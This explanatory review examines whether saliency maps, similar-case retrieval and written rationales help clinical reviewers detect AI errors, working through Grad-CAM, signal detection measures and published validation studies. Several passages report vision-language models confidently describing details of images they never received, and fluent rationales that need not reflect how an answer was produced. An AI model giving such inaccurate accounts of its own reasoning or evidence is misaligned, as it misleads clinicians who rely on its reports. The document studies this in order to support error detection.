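# Whether explanations and saliency maps help reviewers catch AI errors

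## What explanations and saliency maps show, and how error detection is measured

AI tools that help people make decisions often show an explanation beside their answer. In medical imaging, the most familiar kind is the saliency map, or heatmap, a coloured overlay that scores how much each part of an image contributed to the model's output. Most researchers who study when people should follow AI advice have proposed explanations as a way to help people judge when to follow it, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues note in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). The hope is that people who can see the reasons for an answer will notice when it is wrong.

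Suppose a patient with obesity comes to hospital with respiratory failure, and the chest X-ray shows pneumonia. An AI tool rates heart failure as highly likely, and its heatmap colours the lower part of one lung red. Pneumonia and heart failure can both change how the lungs look on an X-ray, and the doctor cannot tell from the heatmap which of the two the model responded to, or whether it responded to either. When deciding whether to accept the rating, the doctor may still see the red patch as a reason to agree, because it lies where disease could well be.

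The case is invented, but its elements come from a real experiment described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Researchers gave clinicians real cases of respiratory failure together with an AI rating for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One always rated heart failure as highly likely when the patient's body mass index was 30 or above, according to Syfrah, a website with a copy of the trial record.

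The doctor in this story is a reviewer, a person who sees an AI output and decides whether to accept, change or reject it. An explanation is anything the tool shows with its output to indicate why it gave that output, such as a heatmap, a set of similar past cases or a few written sentences.

### Errors that follow expectations

The heart-failure model makes a prior-driven error, meaning that its output is wrong because it relies on what is usual or correlated (a heavy patient, a typical finding, a clinical context) instead of the evidence of disease in the image. These errors are hard for a reviewer to catch because the output is often believable. Heart failure is a reasonable guess for many patients with obesity and breathing trouble, and a doctor may rely on the same association.

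Image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label or a score, can learn to rely on medically irrelevant features without anyone intending it. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that some COVID-19 models used the marker that identifies a film from a portable X-ray machine. Staff tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the marker helped predict a bad outcome even though it showed nothing about the lungs. A patient with mild illness could then get an alarming score because their film came from a portable machine. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* cites similar findings by DeGrave and colleagues, whose COVID-19 classifiers relied on side markers, annotations and image borders.

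Vision-language models answer written questions about images, and the question gives them another source of expectations about the answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports an audit of eight such systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays. The auditors kept each question fixed and changed the image. One model answered yes whatever the image. Four others used the image, but when the auditors substituted an X-ray with the opposite label, which reversed the correct answer, these models repeated about half of the answers they had previously got right. A medical model that received only the question text scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that also received the image.

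Much of that score came from the make-up of the questions. On the part of the test that asked only about findings that were present, the text-only model scored 91.8%, and answering yes every time would have scored 100%. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) likewise argues that accuracy on the standard benchmarks overstates visual reasoning and hides how much models rely on shortcuts in the text. A hospital that looked only at a model's accuracy could therefore miss a tendency to answer from the question.

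### How Grad-CAM produces a heatmap

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a common way to compute a saliency map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional neural networks, which are image models that pass small filters over a picture in successive layers. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Filters in late layers respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and their feature maps still show roughly where those patterns are. Grad-CAM uses these late feature maps, usually those from the last convolutional layer.

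The network first processes the image in the normal way. This gives a set of feature maps, $A^1, A^2$ and so on, and a raw score $y^c$ for each possible label $c$. The user, or the software, picks the label to explain. Grad-CAM then calculates the gradient of that label's score with respect to every cell of every feature map, meaning how much the score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. It averages these gradients over all $Z$ cells of a map to get one weight for the whole map:

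$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ run over the rows and columns of feature map $k$. A large positive weight means that stronger responses in that map push the score for label $c$ up, and a negative weight means that they push it down. The method multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces every negative total with zero, an operation that engineers call ReLU:

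$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

For example, two feature maps might have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell where the maps hold the values 2 and 1, the total is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the cell gets some colour. In a cell where they hold 0 and 3, the total is −0.6, which is set to zero, so the cell stays blank. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want only the features that favour the chosen label. They found that without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question.

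In VGG, one of the networks used, the last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so the resulting map has only 196 values for the whole image. Software enlarges the map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly, and overlays it in colour. This enlargement produces the heatmap's soft edges, which do not trace the edges of a lesion.

A Grad-CAM map explains the score for only one label. The doctor in the opening case sees what raised the score for heart failure. Grad-CAM sets whatever lowered that score to zero, and the support for pneumonia would appear only in a separate map, which the tool may never display. A wrong answer can also have a sensible-looking map. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that seemingly unreasonable predictions had reasonable explanations, and they counted this as a benefit because it helps developers understand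 failures. A reviewer diagnosing one patient might take the same map as support for the wrong label.

### Other explanations, and marked regions

Several methods produce a saliency map by changing the input and measuring how the output changes. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time, reruns the model and records how far the score falls. LIME makes many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. SHAP divides the output among the input features according to each feature's average contribution across many combinations. Running the model repeatedly takes time, whereas Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. Vision transformers are a newer family of image models without convolutional layers. According to the survey *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), researchers explain these models using their internal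 attention scores, often together with gradients.

Similar-case retrieval finds past images that the model represents similarly to the current one and shows them with their known diagnoses, without an overlay, so the reviewer can compare the cases. A written rationale gives reasons in sentences. When a language model writes the rationale, it is another model output, and its reasons are not guaranteed to be the ones that produced the answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that fluent but incorrect rationales may hide errors.

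A marked region is a box, outline or arrow that the AI tool places on the finding it reports. It is easy to confuse with a saliency map because both put a coloured shape on an X-ray. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes a survey in which clinicians judged 20 chest X-rays for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and saw each X-ray again with the AI tool's annotation. This kind of annotation is part of the tool's answer, so the reviewer can look at the marked place and disagree. A saliency map describes the computation behind the answer. A box around healthy lung is therefore an error about the patient, but a saliency map that colours healthy lung may be an accurate record of a model that used the wrong evidence.

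Explanations can be judged on faithfulness, plausibility and verifiability. Faithfulness is whether an explanation reflects what caused the model's output, and plausibility is whether it looks reasonable to a person, whatever the cause. People can and often do rate plausibility by eye, but faithfulness requires separate tests on the model itself. In *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians gave 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. The model had classified all 100 images correctly, so the score doesn't show whether heatmaps for wrong answers would have looked any worse, which a reviewer would need to know. Verifiability, a more practical property, is whether the explanation lets the reviewer check the answer with less effort than solving the task from scratch.

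### Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

Researchers can measure the share of right outputs that reviewers accept and the share of wrong outputs that they accept, which measures overreliance. Each share needs its own denominator because a tool that is right nine times in ten gives reviewers few errors to catch, so a combined rate would mostly reflect how they handle right outputs.

When a task has more than two possible answers, a reviewer can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. For example, a doctor might rightly doubt the label of heart failure but settle on COPD when the patient has pneumonia. Cohen and colleagues therefore define error recovery as rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the correct one. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the correct one, so the distinction doesn't matter.

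Many studies report none of this and instead give overall accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with at least one objective measure of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 reported overreliance, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. The agreement rate alone cannot separate sensible agreement from blind agreement.

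Researchers disagree about how to set up the test. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people should answer once alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Otherwise, they say, researchers can't tell whether the AI's advice led a doctor into a mistake or matched one the doctor would have made anyway. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer to show the advice from the start. They note that many workplaces have no independent first decision and that people may cling to an answer they have already given. Both objections seem sound, and the test should probably match the workflow in which the tool will be used.

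Whichever design a study uses, the two acceptance rates can change because reviewers get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones or because they become more willing to accept everything. Signal detection theory, a set of methods for studying how people distinguish a signal from noise, separates these possibilities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to human oversight of AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to advice-taking, where a "hit" means following correct advice and a "false alarm" means following incorrect advice.

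Let $H$ be the share of right outputs that reviewers accept and $F$ the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", and the criterion $c$ are then:

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[Z(H) + Z(F)\right]$$

The function $Z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. A d′ of zero means reviewers accept wrong outputs as often as right ones, and higher values mean they distinguish the two better. The criterion measures how readily reviewers accept outputs in general. It is negative when they tend to accept and positive when they tend to reject.

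Published values of d′ are not always comparable, because researchers count different events. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) uses the same formulas but counts a hit when a participant correctly finds a theme in a word puzzle, with or without help from an AI. Its d′ therefore measures skill at the puzzle rather than skill at judging the AI.

### How accuracy can rise while error detection falls

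An invented example shows why the separation matters. Reviewers check 100 yes-or-no outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, they accept 85% of the right outputs and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 93% and 65%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 68 | 74.4 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 10 | 13 |
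| Errors caught, of 20 | 10 | 7 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 78 | 81.4 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.52 | −0.93 |

Correct decisions are the right outputs that reviewers accept plus the wrong ones they reject. The total is 68 + 10 = 78 without explanations and 74.4 + 7 = 81.4 with them. A study that reported only this total would show a gain of 3.4 percentage points, even though reviewers caught three fewer of the 20 errors. The total rises because reviewers accept 6.4 more right outputs, which outweighs the three additional errors they accept.

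Discrimination (d′) barely changes, while the criterion shifts a long way towards acceptance. If d′ had stayed the same and reviewers had only become willing to accept 65% of wrong outputs, they would have accepted about 92% of the right ones and made 80.8 correct decisions. Greater readiness to accept therefore accounts for about 2.8 points of the 3.4-point gain. Telling reviewers to trust the tool more might have achieved nearly as much. A reviewer who accepted all 100 outputs without looking would make 80 correct decisions, more than the reviewers without explanations, but would catch no errors.

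The apparent benefit of explanations also depends on how often the AI is right in the test. With the same acceptance rates, explanations raise accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 65% of the time. Cohen and colleagues fixed their AI's accuracy at 60%. In a yes-or-no test at that accuracy, the reviewers above would go from 71 correct decisions to 69.8 with explanations, so the same behaviour would make explanations look harmful instead of helpful.

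Schoeffer and colleagues make the point with a more extreme hypothetical, in which two kinds of explanation each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. The AI, on their figures, is right 70% of the time. With one kind of explanation, people follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct, so they catch every error. With the other, they follow 90% and catch none. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the general reason. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they follow.

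A count of caught errors can mislead too. In a yes-or-no task, a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting every output. The people who caught every error in that hypothetical also rejected 40 correct recommendations in every 100 cases, which a hospital might find intolerable. To show that an explanation improves error detection, a study must find that reviewers accept fewer wrong outputs and still accept enough correct ones to rule out a general increase in rejection. A gain in overall accuracy does not show this, though in medicine the gain may be worth having even if the remaining errors are harder to find.

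## When an explanation can reveal an error

An explanation can help a reviewer detect an error only if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong. If right and wrong answers come with equally sensible heatmaps, a sensible heatmap is no reason to accept an answer. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, shows how large the difference needs to be.

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and a reviewer judges whether each output's heatmap is plausible. In an example from *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a plausible heatmap for pneumonia would highlight the areas of the lungs where a radiologist expects to see signs of the disease. Suppose also that two hypothetical heatmap methods both produce plausible maps for 90% of right outputs. The weak method also produces them for 85% of wrong outputs, and the informative method for only 30%.

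| | Weak method | Informative method |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs with a plausible map, of 800 | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong outputs with a plausible map, of 200 | 170 | 60 |
| Chance of error if the map is plausible | 170 of 890, or 19% | 60 of 780, or 8% |
| Chance of error if the map is implausible | 30 of 110, or 27% | 140 of 220, or 64% |

Before seeing any map, the reviewer should estimate the chance of error at 20%. A plausible map from the weak method lowers that estimate by only about one percentage point, so a reviewer who feels much more confident after seeing one is mistaken. With the informative method, a plausible map lowers the estimate to 8% and an implausible one raises it to 64%.

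Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance that an output is wrong divided by the chance that it is right:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{map})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{map})}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{map}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{map}\mid\text{right})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much the map should change the reviewer's mind. A ratio of exactly 1 means the map provides no evidence about whether the output is right. A plausible map from the weak method has a ratio of 0.85 / 0.90, or 0.94, which barely changes the odds. An implausible map from the informative method has a ratio of 0.70 / 0.10, or 7.

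Even a ratio of 7 does not justify rejecting every output with an implausible map. If the tool were wrong only 5% of the time, the informative method would give implausible maps for 35 wrong outputs and 95 right ones. An output with an implausible map would then have a 27% chance of being wrong, which is high enough to justify a second look at the image.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, tested this condition on real data. They applied 16 heatmap methods to a network that grades brain tumours from MRI, and scored each map by how much of its colour fell inside the tumour, giving more weight to the types of scan that mattered most. For 12 methods, the scores differed significantly between right and wrong predictions. But the two groups overlapped so much that the researchers doubted a doctor could use the difference, because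 the likelihood ratio for any single map can be close to 1 even when the averages differ.

Six neurosurgeons also took part, and their ratings of the maps agreed poorly, so a map that looks plausible to one reader may look implausible to another. Jin and colleagues observed that doctors tended to assume a map faithfully showed how the model had reached its decision, and so accepted or rejected the model's suggestion according to how plausible the map looked. Doctors who did this with maps as weak as those described above would catch few errors.

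### What a map shows for each kind of prior-driven error

People mainly hope that heatmaps will help a reader notice when a model uses the wrong part of an image. Five of the six neurosurgeons said they would look at a heatmap when they doubted the AI's prediction, and five said they would use one to verify its decisions. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reject the hope that current methods will deliver the benefits others have claimed, which include trust among health workers and transparency about AI decisions.

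It is reasonable to hope that an explanation will reveal an error when a model relies on an irrelevant area of an image. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* shows two brain scans on which a tool called ReX highlights the region that led a model to report a tumour. On one scan the region matches the tumour well, and on the other it covers the eyeball. A doctor can see the problem with the second scan without knowing anything about neural networks. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a similar example of a lung cancer model whose explanation highlights an artefact outside the lung. Some COVID-19 models relied on the portable-machine marker, which could be just as easy to spot because it occupies one small place on the film.

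An experiment described in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also offers some support. People studied heatmaps from a classifier that separated huskies from wolves, then tried to predict its behaviour. Every real heatmap method helped them more than a control map unrelated to the model. However, they were learning how the model generally behaved from several examples, which is easier than judging whether a particular answer is wrong.

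The model that used the eyeball had classified the scan correctly. Fok and Weld call this being right for the wrong reason, and point out that a reviewer who distrusts the map may reject a correct answer. A reviewer who avoids that mistake still has to solve the case from scratch. The map is more useful to developers, who can fix the model. According to CHAI, flaws like this led researchers to remove eyes and skulls from brain images before training.

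A map is much less helpful when the model uses the right organ but misreads it, because the colour still falls on a believable place. This happened in the earlier case of pneumonia rated as heart failure. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that knowing which part of an image a network uses doesn't tell the user how the network uses it. In her example, a picture of a dog has essentially the same map for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Demonstrations usually include only the map for the correct label, which hides this problem.

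Maps for competing labels sometimes differ. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) shows a domed building where the "dome" map covers the round upper part and the "palace" map covers the flat lower part. A reviewer could therefore ask for the pneumonia map as well as the heart failure map. If the two looked alike, neither could settle the diagnosis. If they differed, the reviewer would still have to decide which region contained the real disease.

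Diffuse cues, such as a patient's age or the sharpness of the image, have no single location. Networks can detect personal characteristics of this kind. For example, *Essentials for AI Research in Cardiology* cites a model by Gichoya and colleagues that accurately predicted patients' race from medical images alone. A heatmap can only assign scores to places. If a model relied on age, the heatmap might colour the bones, the heart or most of the film, and the reader could not tell from the colours that age was the reason. If some of the colour fell on the lungs, the reader could easily mistake it for evidence of lung disease. Occlusion would have a related difficulty, because covering one patch of a blurred X-ray leaves the rest of it blurred.

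Finally, a vision-language model may barely use the image and still write fluent reasons for its answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked to diagnose from missing medical images, Gemini-3-Pro reported disease more often than normal results. The researchers saw no noticeable difference between descriptions written without an image and those written with one, so a fluent description has a likelihood ratio near 1 as evidence that the model used the image.

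Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. They compare the lowest training loss that a model can reach with the image, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$, and the lowest it can reach while ignoring the image, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

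The right-hand side is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the wording of the question nearly determines the answer, this quantity is small, and training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the image. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so models never learn to decline to answer when given one. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied such images, the original models answered as if the evidence were valid in 45% to 88% of cases. Training with examples of declining cut this rate to between 3% and 18%, but the retrained models also declined to answer for some valid images.

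A reviewer can't identify this failure from one answer. In *Mirage Probes* (2026), researchers must infer it by comparing a model's responses with and without the image. A tool could run that comparison in the background, but the written rationale can't replace it.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They illustrate this with an AI that answers whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. A person who sees only "yes" must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall.

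They compare the maze to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions may take exponentially long to find but can be quick to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may require a huge search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. Similarly, a useful explanation lets a reviewer check the AI's answer without having to find it themselves.

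In support, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies and record whether the person and the AI as a team did better than either alone. The team did better in all five tasks where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

This striking match is less conclusive than it looks because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the studies' results were published. Outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone is also a different standard from catching the AI's errors.

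Verification is harder if the maze has three exits and the AI must choose the one with the shortest path. A drawn path to the chosen exit shows that the route is valid, but the person still has to find the paths to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help much, but that drawing the shortest paths to all three exits would. Their second prediction depends on trusting the AI's drawings, because a person can quickly compare three lines but would have to search the maze again to confirm that each is the shortest route to its exit.

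Much of diagnosis resembles this harder version. A doctor looking at a heatmap over a hazy area must still decide whether the haze is pneumonia, fluid or something else. An explanation may also help a reviewer check one answer but not its opposite. In the simple maze, an invalid path doesn't prove that no valid path exists. Similarly, a box around the edge of a collapsed lung can help a radiologist confirm a pneumothorax, but the radiologist must read the whole film to check that the AI missed nothing elsewhere.

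An explanation can still be worthwhile if it only partly helps a person check an answer. Fok and Weld expect that drawing 90% of a maze path would save enough effort to improve decisions, and Vasconcelos and colleagues have run experiments on the effort of checking. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. A full list of a large linear model's weights is faithful but does little to help people check an answer, while a proof could help a lot even if the model never used it. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn a tool's strengths and weaknesses over time.

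*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a written justification helps people judge an answer. In a small study, 19 undergraduates decided whether a model's answers to difficult maths problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw the answer alone and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. In larger tests with AI raters, rewording a justification without adding information didn't help. The two methods that did help added new information, one from a comparison with the model's other attempts and the other from an external fact-check.

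Checking an answer also requires knowledge of the task. For a prostate scan, the reader needs to know where the prostate is and that dark areas can indicate a tumour. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that without assumptions about such knowledge, an explanation may show people how a model behaves but can't improve their understanding of where it is wrong. In their experiments, people agreed with the model more often when its explanation matched their intuitions. This tendency is a particular problem for prior-driven errors, which often match the doctor's own expectations.

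Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, disagree that verifiability is what makes an explanation useful. They reason that software computes an explanation from the image and the prediction, so the explanation adds no information to them. They prove that an ideal reader, who extracts everything relevant from the image, would gain nothing from the explanation. But real readers overlook things, and a heatmap could draw their attention to a nodule they had missed, even if it proves nothing by itself.

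Guo and colleagues used a large set of chest X-rays to estimate how much different explanations reveal about disease when taken alone. Similar past cases revealed more than LIME or SHAP, but all of them revealed far less than the patient's full data. They also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than which words were highlighted, such as closer reading.

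The two positions are closer than they seem. Pointing out an overlooked nodule makes a diagnosis easier to check, so Fok and Weld could count it as partial verification. Neither account is much help when the doctor has already seen the hazy area and the model has misread it.

### Why the heatmap and the score share evidence

In some networks, the heatmap and the score come from exactly the same numbers. These networks use global average pooling, which replaces each of the last feature maps with the average of its cells. The final layer multiplies each average by a weight $w_k^c$, adds the results and then adds a constant $b^c$, called the bias. With $A_{ij}^k$ again standing for a cell of feature map $k$, and $Z$ for the number of cells, the score for label $c$ is:

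$$y^c=b^c+\sum_k w_k^c\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A_{ij}^k\right)$$

Zhou and colleagues created the class activation map, a predecessor of Grad-CAM, by applying the same weights to each cell before any averaging:

$$M_{ij}^c=\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

Changing the order of the sums in the first equation gives:

$$y^c=b^c+\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j M_{ij}^c$$

The average of the map is therefore the score minus a bias that is the same for every image. Zhou and colleagues set this bias to zero and used sums instead of averages, so their map adds up to the score.

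For these networks, the gradient in Grad-CAM equals $w_k^c/Z$ in every cell, so Grad-CAM produces the class activation map divided by $Z$, with negative values then set to zero. This result does not hold in this form for the original VGG network, which has several more layers after its feature maps, or for vision transformers without a pooling layer of this kind.

When such a network gives a high score for heart failure, its map must contain strong support for heart failure, whether or not the patient has it. A doctor who treats a high score and a strongly coloured map as two independent signs is counting the same evidence twice. Even if the model relies on age, which has no location, that support has to appear in some cells of the map. Many displays also hide the total support. Jin and colleagues, for example, rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, which can make weak support look as vivid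 as strong support.

The identity fixes only the total of the map's values. On a grid of four cells, a map with the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 has the same average as one with 1 in every cell, so the network would give both images the same score. That score would also be the same whether the single bright cell lay on a tumour or on an eyeball. The pattern can therefore carry information about an error that the score does not. However, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), who report the identity as part of a cross-hospital test in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, note that the evidence behind a confident false positive lies in the chest, as it does for a true finding.

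## Tests of saliency maps without human readers

In some networks, a heatmap's values simply add up to the model's score, but the pattern of colours could still contain a clue to an error. Researchers can look for that clue without showing anyone the maps by scrambling a model to see whether its maps change, comparing the maps with radiologists' outlines, or counting how often right and wrong answers come with different maps. These tests can cover hundreds of thousands of outputs, but most don't measure whether a map reveals an error.

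### Scrambling the model

A saliency map can explain a model only if it depends on that model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the image, and recomputed the maps at each stage. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that still looked the same could not have reflected that learning.

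In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. On new images, this network does no better than guessing. If it produces the same maps as a properly trained network, the maps can't reflect any real relation between images and labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where an explanation that stayed the same would explain nothing about the link between scan and diagnosis.

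Grad-CAM passed, and so did the plain gradient map, which records how much the score would change with each pixel. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed. Both methods produced nearly the same maps no matter how many layers the researchers had randomized. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

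Some other methods multiply the gradient by the image itself, and a simple model shows what can go wrong. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixels:

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$$

The gradient at pixel $i$ is the weight $w_i$, so random weights give a map of random noise. Multiplying by the image gives $w_i x_i$. For a white digit on a black background, $x_i$ is zero in the background, so the map is blank there whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape remains visible. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same effect in a large network for everyday photographs. After they randomized several blocks of layers, a bird was still visible in these maps, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed almost at once. A person judging by eye could easily have mistaken the maps for real explanations.

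Whether a method passes also depends on how researchers measure similarity. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps from the scrambled photograph network stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test on chest X-ray networks. A method passed if scrambling the network changed its maps at least as much as switching to another X-ray did. Grad-CAM passed again, but this time Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did too, so a pass on one network under one measure may not hold for other networks or measures.

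### Planting a shortcut

A map that depends on the model may still fail to show that the model relies on the wrong thing. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by building models with known faults. They pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained networks to sort X-rays into bone-age groups. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the tag to other X-rays switched its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. In the comparison networks, adding the tag did so less than 10% of the time. They also planted a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

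The faulty network's maps did highlight the tag on X-rays that carried it. The researchers tested four heatmap methods, not including Grad-CAM, and compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. The methods' average SSIM ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 on the hand X-rays. None of the four reliably revealed the blur.

The maps also coloured the tag when the network ignored it. For sound networks, the match with the ideal tag map was still 0.46 to 0.61. A reviewer who sees colour on a hospital tag may therefore reject a good answer from a model that did not use the tag.

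The remaining comparison used X-rays without a tag, which are all that a user would have if the cue were unknown or rare. For three of the four methods, the maps from the faulty and sound networks had an SSIM of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb. Although the maps differed, Adebayo and colleagues concluded that they would not alert someone who didn't know about the tag.

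That conclusion seems right, because maps also differ between networks without faults. Arun and colleagues trained the same kind of network twice on the same pneumothorax X-rays, from different random starting points. For six of the eight heatmap methods they tested, the SSIM between the two networks' maps was below 0.5. A hospital usually has one copy of a model and no fault-free version to compare it with. Even if it had one, its staff could not tell whether a difference between the maps came from a fault or from chance in training.

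*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more positive, with a full title stating that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. The paper proposes a way to score any type of explanation for this purpose. Like the work it responds to, it relies on comparing explanations from faulty and sound models. A method could do well in that comparison and still be of little use to a doctor who sees only one model's maps.

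Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also showed explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Each person rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, so they were judging whole models rather than single answers. People who were not warned about shortcuts gave the faulty classifiers a median of 3 with any of three kinds of explanation and 4 with none. The explanations made them a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifiers. Among people who were warned, only the group using TCAV rejected the faulty classifiers, with a median of 2. In TCAV, the user names a concept, such as "striped pattern", and the software measures how much the model's answer depends on it. The warned group with heatmaps still gave a median of 3.

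### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

A more obvious test is whether the heatmap highlights the disease. Arun and colleagues applied eight heatmap methods to two public collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax and the other with boxes around pneumonia. They treated every pixel as a separate yes-or-no prediction. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect map.

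They also scored a crude control, the average of all the outlines in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For pneumonia, the average outline beat every method except XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image. For pneumothorax, four methods did significantly worse than the average outline, and Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from it. A map can therefore look well placed just because a disease tends to appear in the same part of the chest. The map would look equally sensible for a patient without the disease, as in a prior-driven error.

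XRAI highlighted the location of disease most accurately, but it failed the scrambling test on both collections, so its accuracy may come more from the structure of the X-ray than from anything the network learned. Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to know where a disease is should use a network trained to locate it, which marks a region instead of producing a saliency map.

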